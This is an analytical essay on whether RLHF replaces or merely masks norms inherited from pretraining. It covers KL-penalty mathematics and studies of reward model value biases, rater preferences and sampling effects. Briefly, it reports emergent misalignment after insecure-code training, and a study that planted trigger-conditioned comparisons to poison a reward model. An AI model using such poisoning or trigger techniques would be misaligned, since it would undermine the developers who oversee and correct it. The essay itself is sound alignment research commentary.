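Resnik would not accept a model's ratings as evidence in any case. He thinks a model's direct answers have no necessary connection to the biases in its representations, and mentions a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real. There is good evidence for such gaps, including the OLMo model that didn't follow its own advice to Dana. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap in a task unrelated to ethics.

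But a model that can explain why the assumption at the party is offensive has the relevant information in its weights, so it has a basis for acting on the distinction. It may not use that information when it screens job applicants, but training can affect whether it does, since the test that found a gap in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B detected none in Tulu 3.

### The case against RLHF

Even if pretraining gave models no way to tell the statements apart, later training might still remove harmful biases. Someone who learned to spell from a badly proofread newspaper couldn't tell its regular misspellings from correct spellings, but a teacher could still point out the errors. Human feedback is supposed to do the same for models, but Resnik gives four reasons to doubt that it can.

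One objection is that the raters' judgments are contestable. OpenAI told the people rating InstructGPT's answers that harmful output included "abusive, threatening, or offensive language". Raters will disagree about what is offensive, and remarks that are unacceptable in public may be fine among members of a marginalized group. Developers also choose the raters and write their instructions. Resnik concludes that RLHF replaces one set of poorly understood biases, absorbed from an enormous number of writers, with another set inferred from far fewer people. This is a serious objection to the practice, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, because if the raters' biases replace the inherited ones, the inherited ones are no longer there.

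Norms also change, sometimes faster than companies release models. During the Great Depression, people looked down on those who wore glasses. The pandemic changed handshake etiquette within weeks, and the #MeToo movement changed what people would disclose about sexual harassment almost as fast. A model trained on last year's judgments may therefore apply last year's norms. This is a reason to repeat the feedback, but it is little evidence about whether feedback works. The problem is greater for pretraining, which usually costs much more to repeat.

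Resnik's third reason is the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to its starting point. Without it, a model can drift into gibberish that happens to earn a high reward. Developers therefore have to push hard enough to weaken the harmful associations but not so hard that they lose the useful ones. Of his reasons, only this one describes a mechanism for keeping inherited norms in place. The strength of this argument depends on how far a model has to move to change a norm. The penalty applies to output probabilities, and treating female applicants fairly might require only small changes to these, in a small share of answers. The penalty also doesn't directly restrict changes inside the model.

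Finally, nobody can see clearly what RLHF has done to a model's internal structure. Resnik's main example is the emergent misalignment that followed training on insecure code. He compares reducing bias to squeezing a balloon, where pressing on one part makes another bulge. He also asks how anyone would know, if a second round of training removed a hidden bias, that there wasn't another one deeper down.

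They might not, but the same ignorance makes it hard to know that the old bias is still there. Emergent misalignment is also an odd example to support the theory that training changes only the surface, since the change spread to unrelated subjects and was easy to reverse. The effects of beneficial training may spread through a model's connections as widely as those of harmful training.

These reasons show that feedback is an unreliable way to remove a bias and that success is hard to confirm, but they don't show that removal is impossible. Resnik's main evidence that feedback has left a bias in place comes from experiments by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found prejudice against speakers of African American English in models that gave favorable descriptions of African Americans when asked directly.

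### Objections and replies

One early reader asked Resnik how he knew that models don't discover the relevant distinctions from text. Resnik concedes that he has no proof, but he thinks his argument is strong enough that anyone who disagrees should offer either a counterargument or evidence beyond the model's own answers. The steering experiments by Abassy and colleagues begin to provide such evidence, although they changed a rating of a sentence rather than a decision about a person.

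Another reader asked Resnik what evidence would change his mind. He answered that the question shouldn't be purely empirical. Doctors trust a new cancer treatment partly because trials succeed and partly because they understand how it works, which tells them what side effects to look for. Without that understanding, he expects testing and patching to go on endlessly, with new problems appearing as old ones are fixed. This is a sensible standard for safety, but it makes his view hard to refute, because no number of good test results could count decisively against it.

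He concedes more about the harm that biased models do. When a reader asked for evidence, he found surprisingly few systematic studies of harm in the real world, because nearly all the research tests models under artificial conditions. He replies with an analogy to medicine, where signs of potential harm are enough to delay a drug. He answers the complaint that people are biased too by arguing that society has long experience of human biases and of ways to counter them, and that a model's design is easier to change than a society.

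Some readers thought Resnik's conclusion was obvious, because nobody has a neutral standpoint and feedback can only replace one set of biases with another. Resnik is sympathetic to this view. He also accepts that his conclusion depends on how developers build models now, using a huge and largely unselected body of text and no other evidence about the world.

He suggests building models that separate a word's stable meaning from what it conveys in context. The meaning of "nurse" includes nothing about gender, so a system could in principle stop gendered associations from influencing certain decisions. But that meaning includes nothing about blue clothing either, so the proposal would only separate the statement about healthcare from the other two. Somebody would still have to tell the system, through human feedback or in some other way, that guessing from the clothes is fine and guessing from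 the dress isn't.

Others have mostly responded to the claim about pretraining. In a short blog post, Downes doubts the claim that models can't tell meaning from statistical generalization, but doesn't develop the point. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing bias while a model generates text, repeats Resnik's conclusion and says that developers need to rethink the design of these systems if it is correct.

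### What the view predicts

If feedback only hides inherited norms, it should change what a model says about a group when asked directly but have much less effect on indirect measures, such as the jobs the model suggests for someone who writes in a particular dialect. A similar drop in bias on both measures would count against this view, especially if the indirect test was unlike anything in the feedback.

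The view also predicts that biases will reappear in areas the feedback didn't cover. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stereotypes in stories written by 23 models from ten providers, offers some support. A quarter of the harmful associations it found appeared in at least half of the models, which the study interprets as a hint of a structural origin. Twelve models linked Jewish characters with financial jobs, while only three linked women with administrative jobs. Perhaps developers had trained against the familiar stereotype about women and missed others. But the study doesn't compare models before and after feedback, and similar post-training could also give models similar stereotypes.

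This prediction should be applied carefully, because almost any new fault could be interpreted as the old one reappearing elsewhere. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested whether models treat groups differently when they should. In one question, a shop bans hats, and the model must say which the shop might refuse to allow at a job interview, a baseball cap or a hijab. US law generally requires employers to accommodate religious dress, so the correct answer is the cap. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on established fairness tests, but seldom above 0.75 on these new ones. Instructions to be unbiased usually made models worse at recognizing real differences. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would say, after such an instruction, that neither sex was.

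The instructions were prompts, so the result doesn't show what RLHF does. It fits Resnik's picture of a correction that creates a problem elsewhere. But here the model applied a norm of equal treatment to a question of fact, which is a different error from the old stereotype and could happen whether or not the stereotype was still there. To support the view that inherited norms survive feedback, an experiment has to find the same association that the feedback was meant to remove.

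## The view that strong enough feedback can replace inherited norms

Resnik thinks inherited norms survive feedback partly because of the KL penalty. But the penalty also provides the best argument that strong enough feedback can replace them. The training objective with this penalty has an exact solution, so one can calculate how strong the feedback must be to overcome a given inherited preference.

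Lambert comes close to this view, though he writes mainly about abilities, not norms. He expects his elicitation interpretation to hold only for lighter post-training, not for frontier models, whose developers now use far more computing power for reinforcement learning. He also rejects the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and later training only teaches it which format to use. As a counterexample, he points out that base models trained with reinforcement learning on math problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning, then score higher on other kinds of reasoning tests. If training can change how a model works that much, it may be able to change its norms too. But a program that checks math answers gives a much more consistent signal than raters who disagree about tact.

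Early RLHF developers mostly wanted to keep what the model had already learned. In 2017, Natasha Jaques and colleagues called a forerunner of the method "conservative fine-tuning". OpenAI's InstructGPT team used a KL penalty. They also kept rewarding the model for predicting pretraining text, because its scores on standard language tests had fallen.

### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let r(y) be the reward for an answer y, π(y) the probability that the trained model gives it, and π_ref(y) the reference model's probability. Training tries to maximize

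J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, and β sets the price of moving away from it.

The gain from adding a little probability to an answer y is the derivative of J:

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β

At the maximum, this gain must be the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving some probability from an answer with a low gain to one with a high gain would increase J. Setting the gain equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

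π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which derives the formula in much the same way, describes the result as the base policy with an exponential tilt toward reward.

Substituting the formula for π* into the objective gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other solution does as well.

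For two answers A and B, Z cancels out:

π*(B)/π*(A) = π_ref(B)/π_ref(A) × exp([r(B) − r(A)]/β)

Training multiplies the original odds by a factor that depends on the feedback. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum. Its loss comes from solving the formula for the reward and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula.

Some papers use β for the inverse of this constant. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the penalty by β⁻¹, so increasing β weakens the penalty. Under the more common convention, it strengthens the penalty.

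### A worked example

Suppose the reference model gives 90% probability to the ending in which Todd ignores his parents' call (A) and 10% to the one in which he answers (B). Suppose also that raters prefer B 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, B's reward is then higher than A's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

If β is 0.1, the feedback multiplies the odds of B by 1.5^10, or about 58. The odds rise from 1:9 to about 6.4:1, so B's probability becomes about 86%. If β is 0.5, the factor is 1.5², or 2.25, and B's probability reaches 20%. The model is then still more likely to produce the ignored call, although most raters prefer B.

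The difference comes from the size of the penalty. Raising B from 10% to 86% increases the expected reward by about 0.31. The penalty for this change is about 0.16 when β is 0.1 but 0.8 when β is 0.5, which is more than the gain in reward.

The result also depends heavily on where B starts:

| Probability of B before training | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 98% |
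| 10% | 20% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |

In the last row, the rare norm stays rare after feedback, but a slightly larger majority of raters would make it common. With β at 0.1, B would rise from 0.1% to about half if two thirds of raters preferred it, and to 93% if 72% did. The reward gap appears in an exponent, so it can overcome very unequal starting odds.

The penalty protects only what is in the reference model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. If the demonstrations have already changed a norm, the penalty protects the new version. Developers can also update the reference model during training. Wu and colleagues studied ProRL, a family of models whose developers periodically reset the reference model. Each reset lets the feedback multiply the odds of the preferred response again. If B starts at 0.1% and 60% of raters prefer it, one full round of training at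 β = 0.1 takes it to 5.5%, a second to 77% and a third to over 99%.

An answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, because zero times any factor is zero. But an ordinary language model gives every possible token some probability, as Wu and colleagues point out. For the same reason, the old norm never quite disappears. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum. Feedback can make the ignored call as rare as developers like, but only an infinitely bad reward would rule it out.

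### Feedback as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model's probabilities are the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. In the example, the prior favors the ignored call by 9 to 1, and the evidence favors the answered call by 58 to 1.

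When β is small, the model updates on mild preferences as though they were strong evidence. For example, a 60–40 split among raters favors B by 3 to 2. If β is 0.1, the model updates as though it had ten independent pieces of evidence that each favored B by 3 to 2, though the raters supplied only one such split.

Without a KL penalty, training is no longer a Bayesian update, and Korbak and colleagues stress that the model would eventually give only the top-scoring answer even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward itself. The KL penalty counteracts the pressure toward a single answer but doesn't remove it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

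The Bayesian interpretation, which Marks and colleagues applied to characters instead of answers, fits both the selection view and the replacement view. A defender of selection can say that feedback only changes the weights of answers the model could already give, while a defender of replacement can say that enough evidence overwhelms any prior. Because a language model gives every answer some probability, calling a norm "already there" is not very informative without specifying how likely it was. If feedback raises a norm's frequency from one answer in a thousand to nine in ten, it seems more natural to call this replacement.

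Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary. It doesn't explain, for example, why expected reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training, as Anthropic researchers found in 2022. Real training may also stop well before the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. In that case, the length of training matters as much as β.

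### How the penalty distorts raters' preferences

In the example, the raters prefer B 60% of the time, but the model chooses it 20% of the time with the stronger penalty and 86% with the weaker one. A penalty strength β of about 0.16 would match the raters, but a norm that was rarer or more common before training would need a different value.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that training can distort raters' preferences even if the reward model represents them perfectly. The trained model reproduces those preferences on every pair of answers only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, is 1. With a smaller β, training exaggerates the majority view. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and β is 0.1,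 an answer that 70% of raters prefer ends up with more than 99% of the probability. Strong feedback can therefore replace an inherited norm with a more one-sided version of what most raters think.

The team also measured how strong the inherited preferences are between particular answers. They had two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write pairs of answers to the same prompts, and compared the answers' probabilities before reinforcement learning. In most pairs, one answer had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. A reward model trained on human comparisons was much less one-sided. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of this, because a longer answer multiplies together more token probabilities. Huge odds between two answers therefore don't imply an equally strong norm. The relevant odds are between all the endings in which Todd answers and all those in which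 he doesn't.

To try to remove the reference model's influence, they then replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the optimum would match the raters' preferences exactly. Some of the resulting text was nonsense, such as the word "thank" repeated over and over. The method had discarded the reference model's probabilities, which contain its grammar as well as its norms.

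To address this, they used the reference model only to decide which answers count as normal language, and let the raters' preferences set the target among those answers. This reduced the mismatch (measured as KL divergence) between the trained Llama model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57. This result is some evidence against Resnik's worry that developers can't weaken the harmful parts of what a model inherits without losing the useful parts. But the mismatch remained large, and the experiment didn't test social norms specifically.

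### Answers the model rarely gives

PPO and GRPO can reward only answers that the model writes during training, whereas the optimum assumes that training can reach every answer, however rare. If the answered call has a probability of 0.1%, at least one of eight attempts at the story will include it about 0.8% of the time (1 − 0.999^8). If its probability is 10%, that rises to 57%.

If a model rarely produces the answer raters prefer, feedback will replace the inherited norm more slowly, but it may still replace it. A general norm, such as taking one's parents' calls, applies to many prompts. If 1,000 prompts raise it, the model answers each eight times, and one answer in 1,000 follows the norm, about eight prompts will produce an example. Rewarding those examples may make the norm more common in other answers, which gives the next round more to reward. Raters can also favor answers that move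 slightly toward the norm. Developers who don't want to wait can write demonstrations of the rare answer or include it in the fixed pairs used for DPO.

Wu and colleagues tested how far reinforcement learning extends what a model can do, on tasks whose answers can mostly be checked automatically. They gave models up to thousands of attempts at each question before and after training. On a hard graph-coloring task, training raised success on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but both versions solved every question when given 2,048 attempts at each. Across all the tasks, one of the ProRL models solved 48 questions that its starting model never had, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Reinforcement learning mostly made existing successes more reliable, which favors the selection view. But it also produced some new solutions, and the solution to a reasoning problem may be harder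 to find by chance than a politer answer.

Training can also make an acceptable answer rarer although nobody has marked it down. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group of samples provides a training signal but misses some rare acceptable answer. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward, so the group must contain both good and bad answers. If μ is the probability of any acceptable answer, τ that of the rare one, and N the number of samples, the chance of such a miss is

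(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

Suppose half of a model's answers are acceptable, and 1% of all its answers are of a rare acceptable kind. The chance that a group of sampled answers provides a training signal but includes none of the rare kind is 49% with two samples, 92% with eight, 72% with 32 and 8% with 256. Very small groups often provide no signal and very large ones usually include a rare answer, so the risk is greatest with groups of moderate size, which developers often use to save computing power.

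When a group of sampled answers misses a rare acceptable one, the update can make that answer less likely even as acceptable answers become more likely overall. Plyusov and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 10,000 correct actions out of 128,000. In tests on math problems, training with eight samples made a language model more likely to succeed on its first attempt than training with two, but less likely to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. They used automatic rewards and didn't test norms. If the same happens with human feedback, a polite but unusual way of declining an invitation could disappear because the model produced it too rarely during training, even if raters liked it.

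### Why training favors solutions near the starting model

Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (GRPO) that rewarded only success. Both methods could reach high scores on the new task, but GRPO left performance on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it substantially.

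How much the models forgot depended on how far their answers to the new task had moved from the starting model's, measured by KL divergence. A curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with images of digits, and 71% in the language models. In the toy experiment, the size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well.

The team then tested why reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. The two methods differ in two ways: in reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, and it learns from bad answers as well as good ones. A method that rewarded the model's own correct answers and ignored its mistakes behaved much like GRPO. A method that used fixed pairs of good and bad answers from outside sources behaved more like supervised fine-tuning. The model therefore stayed close to where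 it started because it learned from its own answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Suppose every answer is either acceptable or not. Among all the models that give only acceptable answers, the one closest to the starting model in KL divergence keeps those answers in their original proportions. They prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges on the closest such solution the model can represent.

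Feedback may therefore replace the norms it scores and leave the others unchanged. Suppose Todd answers the phone out of duty in three quarters of the endings where he answers, and out of affection in the rest. Rewarding the model for endings where he answers would eliminate those where he ignores the call, but duty would still outnumber affection by three to one. The model would have a new norm about answering but keep its old norm about why people answer. With the small groups that Plyusov and colleagues studied, the more common motive might even increase its share.

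Supervised fine-tuning does not share reinforcement learning's tendency to preserve a model's existing behavior, because its examples can be very unlike anything the model would write. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to follow a route through city streets using directions such as north and east. Before training, the model chose the correct step 80.8% of the time when tested with left and right instead. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, and supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%. If supervised fine-tuning affects norms in the same way, it is more likely than reinforcement learning to overwrite inherited norms, including some that developers meant to keep. This is a guess, because none of these experiments measured norms.

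### What the mathematics leaves to experiment

The formula shows that a KL penalty doesn't make inherited norms permanent. A large enough reward gap can make any answer with a probability above zero the model's usual answer. Whether this happens in practice depends first on how strong the feedback is relative to the penalty. If the penalty is too weak, the model may learn to produce gibberish that scores well, but a strong penalty can also hurt performance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a small model trained with a penalty of β = 0.3 solved only 21% of problems in one math task within eight attempts, compared with 82% when it instead rehearsed its earlier correct answers.

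The feedback also has to be consistent. If 60% of raters in one country prefer that Todd answer and 60% in another prefer that he not, pooling equal numbers of their judgments gives a reward gap of zero. The probability that Todd ignores the call then stays at 90%, however small β is. Korbak and colleagues report that InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72% of the time. If the raters split in the same proportion on every comparison, about 83% of them favored the same answer, easily enough to overturn a strong inherited preference at a β of 0.1. But the 72% figure reflects judgments of whole answers, and raters may agree much more about clarity or accuracy than about manners.

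Breadth is harder to judge because the formula gives the optimum for each prompt separately. Feedback on Todd's story sets the probabilities for that story, but the formula doesn't predict what the model will do when a colleague calls instead of a parent, or when Todd speaks a different dialect. That depends on how training generalizes from the prompts raters saw to the ones they didn't.

The formula also covers only output probabilities, so a rise from 10% to 86% could mean either that the model has lost the old norm or that it has only learned to suppress it.

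## Whether the reward model is independent of the pretrained model's values

The calculations about Todd's phone call assumed that the reward model records the raters' preferences accurately. But the reward model is usually a copy of a language model, often the one developers are about to train, as in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). The copy keeps whatever it learned from text, including any norms the feedback is supposed to correct.

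Even a small bias in the reward model can matter. When 60% of raters preferred the ending in which Todd answers, training with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1) raised that ending's probability from 10% to 86%. If an inherited preference led the reward model to estimate the raters' support at 55%, the same training would raise the probability only to 45%. DPO has no separate reward model, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because the language model still relies on what it learned in pretraining to generalize from the comparisons to new prompts.

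### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model can score any answer, so researchers can look for its values by scoring every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), using the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested ten openly available reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Six were based on Meta's Llama 3 models, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and four on Google's Gemma 2, whose vocabulary has about 256,000. Among reward models from one developer, a Gemma-based one gave its highest score to "LOVE" and a Llama-based one to "freedom".

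Reward models built on the same base model also ranked the whole vocabulary more similarly. But closeness on the leaderboard predicted these similarities much better, and once the analysis accounted for that closeness, the base model added little to the prediction.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the contrast between love and freedom more rigorously on the same ten models. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They varied the adjective ("greatest", "best" or "most good"), the ending ("ever", "in the world" or "of all time") and the way of asking for a single word. The possible answers came from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency concerns the pursuit of one's own goals and includes words such as "success", "skills"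 and "freedom". Communion concerns relationships and includes "love", "friends" and "family". The models score on different scales, so the team compared the words' ranks instead of their scores.

When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. A model that gave certain words high scores regardless of the question would not show this reversal. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the two groups were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. For two bell curves that far apart, a random draw from the higher one is higher than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

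The Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models differ in emphasis, but on average both had more communion words, like "love", than agency words, like "freedom", among their ten top-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged 5 and none.

A second dictionary, based on the five moral foundations, gave less clear results. The Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher as answers to the positive questions, and the Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models also ranked the words higher when the question asked for the worst thing, which looks more like a general tendency to rank those words highly than a moral preference.

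### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited the difference, the language models they were built from should show it too. The team examined the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. The same difference appeared in the instruction-tuned versions, the kind from which developers build reward models, and in the versions with no training beyond pretraining. Google's and Meta's post-training therefore can't be the whole explanation.

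Christian and colleagues then searched for the words on which the two families differ most. The formula linking reward to output probabilities also works backwards. For any two models, one can calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second, and it is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for an answer. The raw ratio can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the team weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, p for the first model and q for the second:

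score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama does so 50% of the time. The word then scores 0.48. A junk token might have a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama. It scores less than 0.00001, even though the ratio between its two probabilities is much larger.

In the comparison from the small Gemma model to the small Llama model, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap mostly grew with model size.

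A model can predict the answer "Love" without valuing it, but the distinction matters less for a reward model. If predicting a word raises its score, training will encourage that word whether or not the reward model values it.

### Training on identical comparisons

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so the team also trained their own from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical comparisons and settings for both. One dataset, Skywork, had about 77,000 comparisons, labeled partly by people and partly by models. The other, Unified Feedback, was much larger, and the team used between 13,000 and 106,000 of its comparisons.

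On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed, then leveled off about a third of the way through without closing. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models shrank with training on more comparisons, and the choice of dataset made little difference. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Training on the Skywork data did not narrow its gap with the Llama-based model at all, and even about 100,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback did not align its preferences with those of either other model.

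The team also tested Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and found that a striking gap remained. But those developers used a method designed to preserve the model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the model's leanings. We therefore don't know whether ordinary training on that many comparisons would close the gap.

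Christian and colleagues conclude that preference modeling can't readily overcome the biases of pretraining. I̶t̶ depends on what the comparisons are about.

 

Presumably few of these involved a choice between freedom and love, so training left the inherited preference mostly unchanged. A side experiment in the same paper suggests that training aimed directly at a preference changes it much faster. To check their scoring formula, the researchers trained the small Gemma model to answer with one of ten words such as "obedience", "duty" and "tradition". After 50 passes through 360 examples, it answered all nine held-out versions of the question with one of those words. This was supervised fine-tuning of a language model, and a reward model might respond differently, but comparisons aimed at the same question would very likely have some effect.

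The experiments have other limits. The trained models had only two or three billion parameters, and the team trained them with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This could make inherited values harder to remove. Agency and communion are only two dimensions of value, and others might need more data. Reward models also normally score long answers rather than one-word answers, and a single word may have a negligible effect on a long answer's score. However, the 2025 study by Christian and colleagues searched for longer answers that scored highly in one Gemma-based model and found similar themes, including "authentic Love".

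### How often reward models contradict their raters

A leaning inherited from the pretrained model would matter less if reward models closely matched the human choices they learned from. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured how often a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, with 435 million parameters, disagreed with the 160,800 human comparisons in HH-RLHF. An earlier version, trained only on other data, agreed with the human choice in 57% of pairs. Training on HH-RLHF as well raised this to 74%, so the model still contradicted about a quarter of the labels it had trained on. In 8% of pairs, the earlier version agreed with the human choice but the later one didn't.

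Even a reward model that captured the majority view perfectly would contradict some labels, because raters disagree with one another. If HH-RLHF's raters agreed as often as InstructGPT's, it would contradict about 17% of the labels. The other nine percentage points of disagreement could come from inherited norms, but also from noisier raters or the model's small size.

Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge which answer in each pair was more helpful or harmless. It rated the two answers equal in 73% of pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the human 86% of the time when both versions of the reward model did too, but only 34% of the time when neither did. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model share a standard of helpfulness and harm, possibly from pretraining, though they couldn't test this without the pretraining data. Mislabeled pairs would produce the same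 pattern, since both models would then be choosing the better answer where the human had not.

Feedback also reversed a preference in their results. The earlier version scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text with otherwise similar features. After training on HH-RLHF, the model scored harmless text 2.09 points higher. Harm was one of the main subjects of the HH-RLHF comparisons, unlike the choice between love and freedom.

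Feedback can also give a reward model faults that don't come from the pretrained model. The 2025 study compared the ten reward models with the users of EloEverything, a website where people choose between pairs of things, people and ideas. The users ranked "Black people" around 200th of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it around 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness caused this, because names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the answers that raters reject. The users weren't a representative sample, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

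### Raters who prefer familiar wording

Even a perfect reward model would pass on the raters' norms, and raters share many norms with the people who wrote the training text. Where raters agree with the text, their feedback strengthens what the language model already learned from it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*Verbalized Sampling*, 2025) found evidence that feedback can have this effect even when raters have no view on the content, because they tend to prefer familiar wording.

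The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The researchers measured how typical each answer's wording was by its average log-probability per token under a large base model. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating. The result was nearly the same whether the base model was Llama 3.1 405B or GLM 4.5.

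Answers matched for correctness can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful. Some of what Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias could therefore be good judgment. They also found that the preferred answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time in four other datasets. However, they couldn't control for correctness in those datasets, and GPT-4 supplied the labels for one of them.

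Their model of the bias adds a term to the reward, where r_true is the answer's real merit and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

The inherited probabilities now count more than once. Suppose raters see no difference in merit between Todd's two endings, and α and β are both 0.1. The exponent is then 2, so inherited odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the ignored call become 81 to 1. Feedback from raters with no preference has raised the probability of that ending from 90% to about 99%.

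Familiarity can also outweigh a real preference. Suppose 60% of raters would choose the answered call on its merits, which gives it a lead of 0.41 points. If α is 0.2, its unfamiliarity lowers its score by 0.44 points, and slightly more than half of the raters choose the ignored call. Training with β at 0.1 reduces the answered call's probability from 10% to about 7%. Weakening the KL penalty helped the answered call in the earlier example, but here it would make that answer even rarer. These values of α are only illustrations. The estimates from HelpSteer, 0.57 and 0.65, use averages per token and don't apply directly to the probabilities of whole answers.

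Collecting more comparisons narrowed the gap between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models, but it wouldn't remove a preference that the raters themselves have. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about typicality bias. It also notes that the loss of variety isn't inevitable, since some models give more varied answers than humans do.

In 2025, Christian and colleagues found that most of the ten reward models they studied gave higher scores to more common words, even as answers to a question about the worst thing ever. They suspected that word frequencies learned by the base models had affected the scores, but the reward models could also have learned to favor common words from raters who prefer familiar ones.

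Training can make less typical answers rare without erasing them, at least in creative writing. When Zhang and colleagues asked fully trained assistants for several answers at once, with a probability for each, the poems, stories and jokes were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from an ordinary request.

### Whether the difference reaches the assistant

Christian and colleagues expect assistants to reflect their reward models' preferences, because training pushes assistants toward the answers those models score highest. But they measured only the scores and didn't train any assistants.

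*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much of a reward model's preference the language model picks up. The researchers planted comparisons in the training data that taught a reward model to favor a distinctive kind of answer whenever a document contained a trigger. The reward model learned a strong preference, but after reinforcement learning the language model showed only about 17–23% of it. The researchers attribute the loss to the KL penalty, so a weaker penalty might transfer more of the preference. An artificial preference that applies only to certain documents may also transfer less easily than a general preference for love or freedom.

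Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, measured values in the trained models themselves. They used scenarios from a study of politeness in people. In one, somebody asks how their cake tasted, and the speaker privately gives it a rating from one to five stars. The model picks one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a formula in which the speaker weighs three aims:

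value of a remark = w₁ · information + w₂ · kindness + w₃ · impression

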